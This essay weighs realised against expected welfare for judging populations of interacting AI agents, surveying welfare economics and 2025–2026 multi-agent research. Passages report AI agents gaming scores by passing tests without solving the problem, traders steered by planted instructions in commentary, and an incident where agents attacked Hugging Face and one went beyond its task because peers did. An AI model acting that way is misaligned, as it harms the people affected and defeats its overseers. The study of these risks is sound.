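# Judging AI populations by realised or expected welfare when catastrophic risk builds up

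## What it means to judge a risky population of AI systems

An AI population is a collection of many AI systems that act at the same time and affect one another, with no single goal or controller. Its members may belong to different firms, follow different instructions, and interact only through shared markets and networks. Judging such a population means deciding whether people are better off with it. This is hard when the population brings a steady gain every year but also carries a small, growing chance of a very large loss, because people can count the gains, while the loss is only a probability until it happens. Welfare economists have argued about such judgements since the 1950s, when John Harsanyi published two papers that opened the way to a theory of social welfare under uncertainty, as Mongin and Pivato recount in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. Much of the argument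 since then has concerned the terms "ex ante" (before the event) and "ex post" (after the event), which cover more than one distinction.

### Why human welfare is the benchmark

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions of their own) achieving together what none could achieve alone. One agent takes on a financial report, a second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses the trends. This is still a team, since the first agent directs the others. The paper also describes a looser arrangement, closer to a population as meant here, in which agents trade services and prices coordinate their work. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, expect such economies to grow because the most capable models cost too much for most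 tasks, which creates demand for many cheaper, more specialised ones.

People usually judge an AI system by comparing what it does with what somebody wanted. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines alignment this way, as the problem of getting an individual system to act on the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation for whom it acts. A population has many principals, and their wishes conflict. Two trading agents could each serve their own client faithfully and together wreck a market that both clients need, even though neither client's instructions were mistaken. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the general point that individually safe agents do not necessarily make up a safe system. It finds that even when one organisation governs every agent, errors can cascade from one agent to the next and agents can settle on a false consensus.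 When several organisations are involved, it is even harder to say who is responsible, which Tomašev and colleagues call a "problem of many hands".

So the standard has to come from outside the agents. One candidate is the group's own habitual behaviour. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 copies of the same language model. They repeatedly picked one copy, told it which of two opinions each of the others held, and had it choose one. They counted a group as misaligned when it settled on the opposite of the opinion it reached when it started evenly split. This standard can be measured exactly, but meeting it doesn't necessarily make anybody better off. If the group's default opinion were harmful, departing from it would be an improvement.

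Judging a population of AI systems by human welfare avoids having to settle what the population as a whole is aiming at, and the standard stays the same however the agents' own principles change over time. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) measures human welfare by the beer that reaches humans in a small model economy. AI agents grow barley or hops, trade with one another to brew beer, and then decide how much beer to send to humans and how much to spend on acquiring more farms. An agent that puts weight α on humans sends them the share α/(1+α), so a weight of 1 means half the beer and a weight of 0 means none.

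Chassang treats humans as a single recipient, but people's interests differ. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) objects that the interests of humanity are neither well defined nor consistent. AI systems that raise productivity may greatly benefit the richest 0.01% while deepening poverty and pollution elsewhere, and whether that counts as success depends on which group's welfare we consider. This is a good objection to treating "human interests" as a single thing, but welfare still seems usable as a benchmark if we specify a welfare level for each person and an explicit rule for combining those levels.

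Welfare economics has a standard way to set out this problem, which Fleurbaey (2009) uses in *Assessing risky social situations*. It is a table with a row for each person and a column for each possible outcome. Each column has a probability, and each cell holds that person's welfare in that outcome. The numbers can represent any notion of advantage that the evaluator thinks relevant, but Fleurbaey assumes that they are fully measurable and comparable between people. This is a strong assumption, and any use of "units" of welfare depends on it, including in the example further on.

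### Two distinctions under one pair of words

Mongin and Pivato first use ex ante and ex post to distinguish people's preferences before uncertainty resolves from their preferences afterwards. When they discuss equality, they use the same terms to distinguish two orders of calculation. Under their ex ante egalitarian criterion, one first works out what each individual's uncertain situation is worth to that individual, then assesses how those values are spread. Under their ex post criterion, one first assesses the spread of welfare in each possible outcome, then brings in the probabilities. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015) make the same distinction. The ex ante approach applies an inequality-averse criterion to individuals' expected utilities, and the ex post approach takes the expected value of an inequality-averse measure of social welfare.

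Both the ex ante and ex post calculations are made before anyone knows the outcome, even though "ex post" sounds like hindsight. *Welfare-Based Ex Post Egalitarianism* (2007) describes the ex post approach as advice to a policymaker who still faces uncertainty and should care about how much equality a policy can be expected to produce. Someone who points to an AI population's good record so far is therefore reporting how things have turned out, which needs no probabilities, rather than applying an ex post criterion.

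*Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (Ke and Zhang, 2026) includes a small example that illustrates the order of calculation. A policy gives one of two people an income of 1 and the other an income of 0, with each person equally likely to receive the 1. Suppose the policymaker dislikes inequality and scores an income pair by adding the square roots of the incomes. The square root is one convenient choice; Ke and Zhang leave the function general.

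- People first: each possible outcome scores √0 + √1 = 1, so the policy scores 1.
- Possible outcomes first: each person expects an income of ½, and the pair (½, ½) scores √½ + √½, or about 1.41.

A policy that gave each person ½ for certain would score 1.41 on either method. The gamble is clearly worse than this sure equal split if we combine people first, but equally good if we combine outcomes first. Ke and Zhang call these procedures "first-aggregation-then-expectation" and "first-expectation-then-aggregation", and describe them as useful but mutually incompatible.

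The same distinction between ex ante and ex post appears in fields that have little to do with income, but the definitions differ, and carrying one into another field leads to misreading. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), which studies rules for placing a shared facility, compares the highest expected cost any person faces with the expected value of the highest cost. If a coin toss decides which of two people bears a cost of 10, the first quantity is 5 and the second is 10. The study distinguishes this usage from a common one in work on fair division, where an allocation is fair ex post only if it is fair in every possible outcome. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) applies the terms to Harsanyi's thought experiment, in which a person has an equal chance of occupying every position in society. The uncertainty is about which position one will occupy, and equal treatment ex ante is compatible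 with extreme inequality once the positions are filled.

For one rule the order makes no difference. If society's welfare is the plain sum of individual welfare, then adding up each person's expected welfare gives the same number as taking the expectation of the total, because both procedures add the same cells of the table with the same weights:

Σᵢ Σₛ πₛ Uᵢₛ = Σₛ πₛ Σᵢ Uᵢₛ

Here *i* runs over people, *s* over possible outcomes, πₛ is the probability of outcome *s* and Uᵢₛ is person *i*'s welfare in it. The order matters only for rules that depart from the sum, for instance by giving extra weight to the badly off. (A theorem of Harsanyi's gives the sum a special standing.)

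Put together, timing and order leave four views of how to judge a risky population.

- **Realised welfare** is how well people have actually fared up to the date of judgement.
- **Expected total welfare** is the sum of everyone's welfare in each possible outcome, weighted by the probability of that outcome.
- **Each person's prospect**, the range of outcomes that one person faces with their probabilities, is the starting point of the ex ante criterion, which works out every person's expected welfare and then combines people.
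- **The distribution in each outcome** is the starting point of the ex post criterion, which values the whole of society in every possible outcome and then takes the expectation.

Research on AI already uses some of these criteria without naming them. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) considers many kinds of people who use one algorithm. Its first objective is the sum of their expected utilities, weighted by how common each kind is. Its second, uplift, is met only if every kind of person can expect to do better with the algorithm than alone. An algorithm that left half its users 10 units better off and the other half 1 unit worse off would do well on the sum but fail to achieve uplift.

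### Tail risk, hazard and correlated loss

Combining welfare over people is mathematically similar to combining it over possible outcomes. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) observes that the population plays the same role in welfare economics as the set of possible states does in decision theory, and that an attitude to inequality corresponds to an attitude to risk. Judging a society by the welfare of someone near the bottom of the distribution is like judging an insurance portfolio by its bad years, which is the idea behind the measure called value-at-risk. The parallel helps with the formulas but hides a practical difference, because the people near the bottom of a society exist and can be found, while the bad outcomes of an AI population may not have happened yet.

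A tail risk is a small chance of a very large loss. The hazard is the chance that the loss occurs in a given year, if it has not occurred already. The hazard can stay constant or rise over time. If it rises, a long good record is a poor guide to future risk, because much of the record comes from the earlier, safer years.

A correlated loss affects many people or systems at once because they share a cause. Suppose each of 100 people has a 1% chance this year of losing 4 units of welfare. If the losses are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one person suffers a loss this year, and someone almost certainly will within a few years. If one event would affect all 100 together, there is a 99% chance that nothing happens this year and a 1% chance of losing 400 units. The total expected loss is 4 units in both cases, and each person faces the same risk, but a few years of observation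 would probably reveal only the independent risk.

There is some reason to expect the correlated pattern in AI populations. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents may be copies of a single base model, so a flaw in one could be a flaw in all. Their proposal for making agent markets safe stacks several layers of protection, which they say would be robust enough if the layers' failures were largely uncorrelated. Three independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in a thousand, but if a common cause defeats all three, the figure can be as high as one in ten.

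### A worked example

Suppose that an AI population adds 3 units of welfare a year. The chance of a catastrophe in year *t*, if none has happened yet, is *t*/1000, so it rises from 0.1% in the first year to 2% in the twentieth. A catastrophe can happen only once and removes 400 units, and the yearly gains continue after it. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, and are meant to show differences between the views that a realistic model might obscure. The separate evidence that real AI populations can combine steady gains with growing danger mostly dates from 2025 and 2026.

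The chance that no loss has occurred by the end of year *n* is the product of the yearly chances of escape:

(1 − 0.001) × (1 − 0.002) × … × (1 − *n*/1000)

The gains arrive whether or not the loss occurs, so the expected total after *n* years is 3*n* minus 400 times the chance that the loss has occurred. After 20 years that chance is 19.1%, so the expected total is about 60 − 76, or −16.

| End of year | Hazard in that year | Chance of no loss so far | Record if no loss | Expected total |
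|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.7% | 97.2% | +21 | +9.9 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 94.6% | +30 | +8.5 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 80.9% | +60 | −16.2 |

The record and the expected total start to move in opposite directions in year 8. The expected value of running the population for a year is 3 units minus 400 times that year's hazard, so it is zero at a hazard of 3/400, or 0.75%. The expected loss is 2.8 units in year 7, which is less than the gain, and 3.2 units in year 8, which is more. (Seen from the start, the year 8 figure is about 3.1, because there is a small chance that the loss has already happened by then, but this is still more than 3.) The expected total therefore peaks at the end of year 7 and drops below zero in year 15. Meanwhile, the record of a population that has escaped the loss rises by 3 units every year, including year 8. By year 20 such a population can show a gain of 60 units, even though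 the expected value of its twentieth year was 3 − 8 = −5 units.

After 20 years, people have either gained 60 units of welfare, with a probability of about 81%, or suffered a net loss of 340, with a probability of about 19%. The expected total is −16 units, although no possible history has that total. Someone who judges by realised welfare will approve of the population about four times in five. Someone who judged by expected total welfare at the start would have rejected a 20-year run but accepted a seven-year run, provided that shutting the population down also removed the hazard.

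The verdict depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the loss is 100 units instead of 400 and nothing else changes, the expected total after 20 years is about +41, and the two views agree as long as the loss has not happened. The example makes the simplifying assumption that the loss can happen only once, so the expected total starts to rise again after about 65 years, when the loss has very probably already happened. With a danger that could recur, the total would behave differently. The example also adds the years together without discounting, which is a further choice. Berger and Emmerling (2017), in *Welfare as Simple(x) Equity Equivalents*, treat inequity between generations alongside inequality between people and uncertainty about the state of the world, and show that the order in which one combines the three affects the evaluation.

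The example so far gives only totals, but the two remaining views also depend on who bears the loss. Suppose 100 people share the gains equally, so that each gains 0.6 units over 20 years. If they also share the loss equally, each person's expected welfare is a hundredth of the total, about −0.16, so everyone has a poor prospect. Suppose instead that the whole loss falls on ten people who can be identified in advance, at 40 units each. Ninety people then have a certain gain of 0.6, and ten can expect to lose about 7. The expected total is still −16, but a vote on the population would pass by ninety to ten. In a third case, the loss also falls on ten people, but they are chosen by chance when it happens. Everyone's expected welfare is −0.16 again, but if the loss happens, ten people are ruined and ninety are unharmed. The ex ante criterion gives the same verdict on this case as on equal sharing,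 while the ex post criterion can distinguish them if it gives any weight to equality.

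## How AI populations can raise welfare while danger builds up

The worked example assumes a hazard that rises every year but does not explain why. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests several possible reasons. They deserve different amounts of weight, because some of the research tests AI models directly, some simulates small economies, and some is mathematical theory or plain argument.

### Shared errors that do not cancel out

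A large group often decides better than any one member because individual mistakes point in different directions and cancel out. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, study what happens when the mistakes point the same way in a market where AI systems trade one asset. They split each trader's order into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. For example, if an asset worth $120 sells for $100, the corrective part is the buying explained by the $20 gap. The non-corrective part is everything else, such as a response to recent price trends or the tone of the news.

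Suppose there are *N* traders, the non-corrective part of each order has variance σ², and the average correlation between any two traders' non-corrective parts is ρ. The variance of the group's average is then

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

The left term shrinks as the group grows. The right term does not contain *N*, so the variance cannot fall below it, however many traders there are. If ρ is zero, 100 traders together have a hundredth of the variance of one trader. If ρ is 0.5, the variance never falls below half that of one trader. The formula would also hold for human traders, so the empirical question is how large ρ is for actual AI models.

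To measure the floor, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the price gap, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per model and scenario, removed the part that a linear response to the gap could explain, and correlated what was left for each of the 21 pairs of models. The floor was 0.010, against a variance of 0.021 for a single model, which implies a correlation of just under a half. By the formula, eight such models together would have a variance of about 0.011, compared with less than 0.003 for eight independent models.

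More capable pairs of models also behaved more alike. Average capability strongly predicted a pair's correlation on either of the two capability measures that Ross and colleagues tried, while having the same developer made no significant difference. If this is right, buying models from several companies offers little protection. However, the 21 pairs are drawn from only seven models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be. The leftover behaviour also need not be a mistake, since two models that both respond sensibly to volatility would count as correlated.

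The researchers then simulated a market over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later dropped to 90. AI traders replaced "noise traders", who buy and sell at random, and all the AI traders in a market used the same model. Over five runs per setting, the average gap between price and true value fell steadily as the share of AI traders rose, for all three models tested. A good record would reflect this kind of gain.

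In a further simulation, with three runs per setting, every AI trader received the same eight pieces of commentary in each round. All eight claimed that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high and told traders to use a lower figure. The pricing error now rose with the share of AI traders. With only AI traders, it was five to seven times as large as with only noise traders. Depending on the model, 42% to 68% of orders pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the commentary was harmless and mixed.

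In ordinary rounds, a growing share of AI traders made prices more accurate but also increased the damage that one shared error could do. In the worked example only the probability of the loss rises, but here its size grows, so the expected loss would rise even if misleading commentary never became more common.

The simulation has serious limits. It covers one asset with few runs, and Ross and colleagues did not vary the number of traders, so they did not test the floor in the market itself. They also imposed the misleading commentary, so we can't infer from the results how often such an episode would occur. Because the commentary included instructions to the traders, the experiment partly measures how readily the models follow instructions in their input.

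### Trust that grows in quiet periods

Ross and colleagues chose how many AI traders took part in their market. In Meng's *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a theoretical model with one simulated path and no data, people choose how much to rely on AI, based partly on how long things have gone well.

In each period, people decide what share of their mental work to hand over to AI. Handing over more raises output immediately, but it weakens their unaided ability, which Meng calls cognitive capital, because people keep their skills by using them. They also accumulate cognitive debt, a stock of AI-assisted work that they could not check or reproduce themselves. The debt does no harm in normal periods, but under stress, for example when an AI system goes down or makes a confident error in an important task, output falls in proportion to the debt.

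Society's leverage is the ratio of its total cognitive debt to its total cognitive capital. In Meng's model, the true chance of a crisis rises with leverage. It also rises with the concentration of the AI market, which makes failures more correlated.

People in the model cannot observe leverage. They estimate the chance of a crisis with a simple rule:

new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × (1 if a crisis has just happened, 0 if not)

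Here λ is the speed of learning, between 0 and 1. Every quiet period multiplies people's estimate of the chance of a crisis by 1 − λ. For example, if λ is 0.1 and people start with an estimate of 30%, their estimate falls to about 10% after ten quiet periods and to under 4% after twenty. As it falls, people hand over more work to AI, which raises leverage and therefore the true chance of a crisis. Meng proves that if the calm lasts long enough, the true chance overtakes the perceived one. The idea comes from the economist Hyman Minsky, who argued that calm periods in financial markets encourage the borrowing that makes the next crisis worse.

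The divergence arises because the learning rule treats the frequency of past crises as a guide to the next one, although the underlying danger is changing. Meng attributes the result to rational Bayesian updating in the introduction but corrects this in a later remark: a person who understood how the chance of a crisis depends on leverage would not necessarily grow more confident in quiet times. Even with correct beliefs, people in the model would still take on some cognitive debt, because they get the extra output now and others bear part of the later loss.

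Meng assumes that AI systems get worse as people rely on them more, partly because the systems increasingly train on AI-generated material. Worse AI makes people rely on it less, which works against the spiral, so the proof also requires growing confidence to have the larger effect on reliance. Meng leaves open the empirical question of whether it does.

In a further result, the expected loss rises at an increasing rate near a threshold level of leverage, because a crisis becomes both more likely and more severe. In another, people under enough pressure to keep up their output respond to an AI failure by using more AI rather than becoming more cautious, and leverage continues to rise.

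Short experiments by other researchers are the nearest thing to evidence. Meng cites one in which Boston Consulting Group analysts who relied heavily on AI did worse than a control group on problems beyond the AI's abilities. This shows over-reliance at one moment, but the model depends on people's abilities eroding over a much longer time.

### Computing capacity diverted from useful work

Little in Meng's model counteracts growing reliance on AI. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks whether market prices could do so. In Pinter's model, each firm gives an AI agent some computing capacity. The agent's objective combines the firm's expected profit with a score it can raise by unauthorised means, such as passing a software test without solving the problem the test was meant to check. The firm's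 owner knows this but cannot enforce how the agent uses the capacity.

Capacity that goes to the unauthorised task is diverted. Diversion makes a common loss, which destroys part of the whole economy's output, more likely. If total diversion is *X* and ξ measures how sensitive the danger is to it, the chance of a common loss is

*q* = 1 − e^(−ξ*X*)

Falling wages restrain diversion even if nobody detects it. When agents divert more capacity, they do less useful work, so firms want fewer workers to go with it and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. Since profit is part of the agent's objective, the agent then gives up more by diverting another unit.

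The danger of a common loss can weaken the restraint. Pinter assumes that the loss cuts firms' profits but leaves the agent's test score untouched. When agents think a loss is likely, future profits count for less in their objective and the score counts for relatively more. They therefore divert more, which makes the loss more likely still. In one numerical illustration, the same economy could settle with agents diverting about 3% of their capacity or about 87%, depending only on what they expect one another to do. Under the formula, the chance of a common loss is roughly 14% in the better case and 99% in the worse one. These numbers are deliberately extreme, and the loss destroys 99% of output. If the loss reduced both parts of the objective equally, this feedback would disappear, although diversion would still endanger other firms.

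In a one-sector economy, if the feedback is not too strong, adding AI capacity increases the danger because agents divert some of the added capacity. Each owner ignores how their capacity affects wages and the shared danger, so together they install too much. In Pinter's illustration, owners install 1 unit, but people would be best off with about 0.86.

With two sectors, the conclusion can reverse. Suppose a final product combines software with devices. If device makers install more AI capacity, they produce more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Useful software work is then more profitable, so software agents move some of their capacity back to it. In Pinter's main example, software agents divert 61% of their capacity and device agents only 0.25%. Expanding the device sector slightly lowers total diversion and raises human welfare, while expanding the software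 sector does the opposite.

Pinter repeated the exercise with 27 combinations of values for the agents' interest in their scores. A small expansion of the device sector raised welfare in 25 of them but reduced total diversion in only 14. In the other 11 of those 25, expected welfare rose even though agents diverted more and the danger increased, because the gain in production outweighed the added risk. So an increase in danger does not by itself show that an expansion was a mistake. The two-sector result disappears if buyers can easily switch between the two sectors' goods.

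The danger does not have to keep growing. In another version of the model, households build up AI capacity by saving. A loss that destroys 20% of income also cuts the next period's capacity by 20%, and the chance of another loss drops from 4.88% to 2.97%. That chance then climbs back to a steady level as saving rebuilds capacity. A loss therefore makes the economy temporarily safer, whereas in Meng's model a crisis under competitive pressure makes it more fragile. The difference depends on whether people can afford to replace what the crisis exposed, and neither model includes data to settle which response is more realistic.

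Pinter asked four language models for realistic parameter values for a hypothetical population of 10,000 software firms over one year. Their twelve central assessments imply that agents would divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, and that the chance of a common loss would be between 0.1% and 1.3%. Among 36 further scenarios from the models, two implied chances of about 68% and 83%. These figures are based on the models' guesses, not on measurements of real firms.

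### Norms that hold and then give way

The agents in Pinter's model have fixed objectives. In the economy of beer-brewing farms introduced earlier, Chassang lets the agents' principles change over time. Each agent has a constitution, a short list of written principles that a language model consults to make the agent's choices.

Each simulation had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, with ten runs for every starting constitution. In each round, 40 farms died and were replaced. Farms that had invested more beer in expansion were more likely to acquire the replacements, which copied their owner's constitution. Beer sent to humans can't be used for expansion, so generous farms grow more slowly. Agents also revised their constitutions after every round, and each farm had a 25% chance of having a randomly chosen principle rewritten from scratch.

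Chassang compared four starting constitutions, all of which told agents to send at least some beer to humans. The simplest set the share at half and placed no conditions on trade. A stricter one also told agents to refuse to trade with partners who did not promise to share. The third, recursive enforcement, added that agents should refuse partners who did not screen their own partners in the same way. The last, pragmatic enforcement, relaxed the trading rules when the population was sharing little, and let agents share less with partners who did not share.

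| Starting constitution | Average share sent to humans | Total beer sent to humans | Total beer brewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing only | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 |
| Sharing, and refusing partners who do not share | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 |
| Recursive enforcement | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 |
| Pragmatic enforcement | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 |

Recursive enforcement kept agents sharing for longer than the two simpler constitutions did. But it did not give humans significantly more beer than the simpler rule of refusing partners who do not share, because its strictness blocked many productive trades. Sharing also faded over time, and by rounds 80 to 100, farms that had started with any of the first three constitutions were sending humans only about 6% of their beer.

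Chassang's mathematical model helps explain why recursive enforcement breaks down more steeply. Suppose enforcers send half their beer to humans and trade only with one another, while selfish farms keep everything but can trade only among themselves. If a fraction *u* of farms is selfish, an enforcer can expect to invest ½(1 − *u*) in expansion and a selfish farm *u*. The two are equal when *u* is one third. Below that point, enforcers grow faster and drive selfish farms out, so the norm looks secure. Above it, selfish farms grow faster, and the refusal to trade hurts enforcers more than it hurts selfish farms. A run of chance changes can push *u* above one third even if enforcers have driven out selfish farms every time before.

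The language-model simulations were less tidy. In most constitutions, commitments to humans gradually weakened, became conditional or were replaced by notes about which seeds grew best, with no sudden turn to selfishness. Refusals to trade also continued after the sharing they were meant to protect had ended, so anyone who judged the population by how strictly its members policed one another would have been reassured for too long.

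When Chassang repeated the experiment with another model, Qwen3-8B, the four constitutions came out in the same order and sharing again drifted downwards. Chassang set the rates of turnover and rewriting high to reduce computation, so 100 rounds don't correspond to any particular length of time. The agents could also read one another's constitutions before trading, which would be hard to arrange in practice.

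Chassang finds some of the same elements in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the investigators' reports that Chassang quotes, agents used a message board to share discoveries, exploits and a mistaken theory of how their task was scored. One agent noted that the attack went beyond its task but carried on, partly because its peers were taking part. The reports do not suggest that the agents made full copies of themselves, so Chassang interprets the episode as ideas spreading between agents. The incident shows that goals can drift in a real AI population, but a single case is little evidence of whether such drift is becoming more likely.

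### A slow loss of human influence

The dangers described so far would eventually show up, as a market error, a crisis or a shrinking supply of beer. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a loss that people might not recognise while it was happening. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present because people can deliberately influence them, by voting, striking or boycotting, and because these systems need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. Consumer spending is around 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century.

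If AI systems replaced most human work, this dependence would fade. People's deliberate influence would weaken too, since AI systems could do strikers' work and boycotters would have little to spend. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose ground to firms that did not. Governments that drew most of their revenue from taxing AI profits would have less reason to represent their citizens.

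Kulveit and colleagues call the milder version of this outcome relative disempowerment. People might continue to get richer, through owning capital, government redistribution or a universal basic income, while AI systems made a growing share of economic decisions. GDP would grow quickly and the shift in power would be easy to miss. In a harsher version, AI systems would compete with people for land, energy and raw materials until some people could not afford basic necessities. Unlike the single loss in the worked example, this danger builds as changing course becomes harder, and the loss may not happen in any particular year.

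One of Pinter's exercises shows that this danger can grow while the danger of a sudden loss shrinks. Pinter held AI capacity fixed but let AI take over more tasks, so the share requiring human labour fell from 65% to 55%. Output rose by about 5% and the chance of a common loss fell from 5.5% to 3.2%, but wages fell by about 11%. The change is a small step towards the economy that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

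Kulveit and colleagues make a conceptual argument and do not measure how far the process has gone. They cite the long stability of labour's share of income to explain why the economy serves people today, but that stability also means this particular measure shows no sign of the change yet. Much depends on whether people could use politics and the ownership of capital to protect their interests once their labour mattered less. Kulveit and colleagues doubt it, because companies that profit from replacing workers would also use their wealth to influence governments and culture. They do not estimate how likely this is.

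### Which findings show a growing hazard

None of this research measures how the hazard from a real AI population changes over time. Chassang comes closest to showing a growing danger. The principles protecting humans weakened in repeated simulations with real language models, though the economy was artificial and change was accelerated. Meng derives a growing hazard mathematically, so the result is only as reliable as the assumptions about how people learn and lose skills.

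The other findings establish only that a growing hazard is possible. Ross and colleagues provide direct experimental evidence that language models share errors. In their simulation, the potential loss grows with the share of AI traders, but they chose when the bad information would arrive. In Pinter's model, the hazard can rise, fall or recover after a loss, depending on the structure of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect a gradual loss of human influence, but no evidence that it has begun. The worked example's steadily rising hazard is therefore a plausible assumption about AI populations, but nobody has yet observed such a rise.

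## The case for judging by realised welfare

Nobody has measured the hazard from a real AI population, so anyone who condemns one for its risks has to rely on a model or a guess. Judging by realised welfare seems to avoid this, because it relies only on what has happened so far.

### What people live through

People live through actual outcomes, so the expected total of −16 units after 20 years in the worked example doesn't describe anyone's life. If welfare matters because of the difference it makes to those who have it, an average over histories that mostly never happen looks more like a planning tool than a measure of how well things have gone. If a population has gone 20 years without the catastrophic loss, its critics can't name anyone who has suffered it.

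Auditors can also check outcomes by counting incomes, illnesses and accidents, and others can repeat the count. They cannot count the probability of an event that has never happened, and modest disagreements about it can reverse the verdict. If the hazard in the worked example were *t*/2000 instead of *t*/1000, the chance of a loss within 20 years would be 10% instead of 19%, and the expected total would be +20 instead of −16. Real estimates differ by much more than a factor of two. The central assessments that Pinter collected from language models differed roughly tenfold. A firm that wants approval can choose a figure near the bottom of such a range, its opponents can choose one near the top, and decades may pass before events provide evidence against either figure. Judging by realised welfare removes the incentive to adjust the probability.

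The record also involves some guesswork. The 3 units a year in the worked example are a gain compared with having no AI population, and nobody can observe that alternative. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hajek argues that objective consequentialism, which judges acts by their actual effects, has highly dubious foundations, and that problems about probability and about what would otherwise have happened are central to moral philosophy. Hajek considers three ways to rescue objective consequentialism, and two of them reintroduce probabilities. The difficulty seems manageable for everyday gains, because economists can compare similar firms or regions that adopted AI at different times. Judging by realised welfare therefore still takes some guesswork, but less than the rival views do.

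### Right acts and sensible decisions

Some moral philosophers hold a related view about individual acts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls actual consequentialism. On this view, whether an act is right depends only on its actual consequences, whatever the agent foresaw, could have foreseen or intended. G. E. Moore defended it in 1912. Broad (1914) compared it with Bertrand Russell's theory, which brings in probable consequences, and found Moore's simpler but at first sight much more paradoxical. On Moore's view, someone who takes every precaution but is unlucky has acted wrongly. Moore made this easier to accept by separating rightness from blame, so the unlucky person may have acted wrongly without deserving blame.

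J. J. C. Smart, in *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), likewise makes rightness depend on the total goodness or badness of an act's consequences. But Smart suggests that an adequate set of moral rules would shrink to a single one, "maximize probable benefit". Taken together, these two claims suggest a distinction between a standard of rightness, which determines what makes an act right, and a guide to decision, which people can follow before they know the results. (Smart is an uncertain ally for Moore, since some philosophers classify him as someone who ties rightness itself to probable results.)

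Moore's standard gives less support to judging by welfare realised up to a given date than it may seem to, because the actual consequences of an act include those that have not happened yet. If the population in the worked example runs for 20 years without a loss and then suffers one in year 21, people have gained 63 units and lost 400. On Moore's view, letting it run that long was a mistake all along, even though no loss had occurred by the end of year 20.

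The best-known objection to actual consequentialism is a case that Frank Jackson published in 1991, which Mason (2013) discusses in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, reports that Michael Zimmerman's version of the case assigns 50 to a complete cure, 40 to a partial one and −100 to death. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected value of −25, compared with 40 for the safe drug.

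Jill should clearly prescribe drug A. Yet she knows it is not the best option, because either B or C is the cure and would do more good. So she can't be trying to do what will actually turn out best. She also can't be trying to do what is most likely to turn out best, because B and C each have an even chance of being the best option and A has none.

AI populations can present the same kind of choice. Suppose the operator in the worked example can use a safeguard that lowers welfare by 1 unit a year and removes that year's hazard. Using it every year guarantees 40 units over 20 years. This can't be the best course, because an operator who knew the future would use the safeguard only in a year when a loss was coming, and about four times in five would never use it. Without that knowledge, using it every year seems sensible, because going unprotected means taking a 19% chance of disaster for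 an extra 20 units. But about four times in five, never using it will produce more welfare over the 20 years.

Defenders of the actual-outcome standard reply that Jackson's case concerns the guide for choosing acts, not the standard for judging them. Mason reports that Fred Feldman considered a case with the same structure and still held that the right act was the one that would actually be best. Others give "ought" two senses: Jill objectively ought to prescribe the cure, but subjectively, given what she knows, she ought to prescribe drug A. The objective sense is useful. If Jill later learns that a patient's blood type determines which drug cures, Mason notes, she will naturally say that the other drug would have been the right one, and she will treat the next patient better.

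Zimmerman objects that Jill wants one answer about what she ought to do. He argues that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes is wrong overall. A conscientious doctor would prescribe the safe drug, so prescribing it can't be wrong, and any theory that implies it is wrong must be false. Smith replies that Zimmerman allows conscientious people to risk doing wrong, so he must let Jill do something she thinks is 99.998% likely to be wrong, but not something she is sure is wrong. It is hard to see why such a small difference in probability should matter so much.

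Smith argues that Zimmerman's reasoning also counts against expected value. Harry, another doctor, can leave a patient's tremor alone or try one of two treatments. He knows the possible results but not their probabilities. If he does nothing, the worst result is that the patient loses the use of a foot. With either treatment, the worst result is the loss of a hand, which is much worse. A reliable colleague tells him that doing nothing does not maximise expected value. Smith thinks that a conscientious doctor would still do nothing. If so, Zimmerman's reasoning would replace expected value with a rule of minimising the worst possible loss, until a case with even less information defeated that rule too. Mason questions the example because the colleague knows probabilities that Harry doesn't, so the best choice given the colleague's evidence may not be the best given Harry's.

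Even if Harry's case fails, Jackson's case does not refute the view that actual results make acts right, because people can use rules that mention probabilities to aim at good results. Feldman adds that utilitarians who find actual results impractical to work with do not solve the problem by moving to expected utility, which is impractical too. However, anyone deciding whether to keep an AI population running must, like Jill, choose without knowing the results. Someone who separates the standard of rightness from the guide to action has conceded that the standard alone can't settle that choice.

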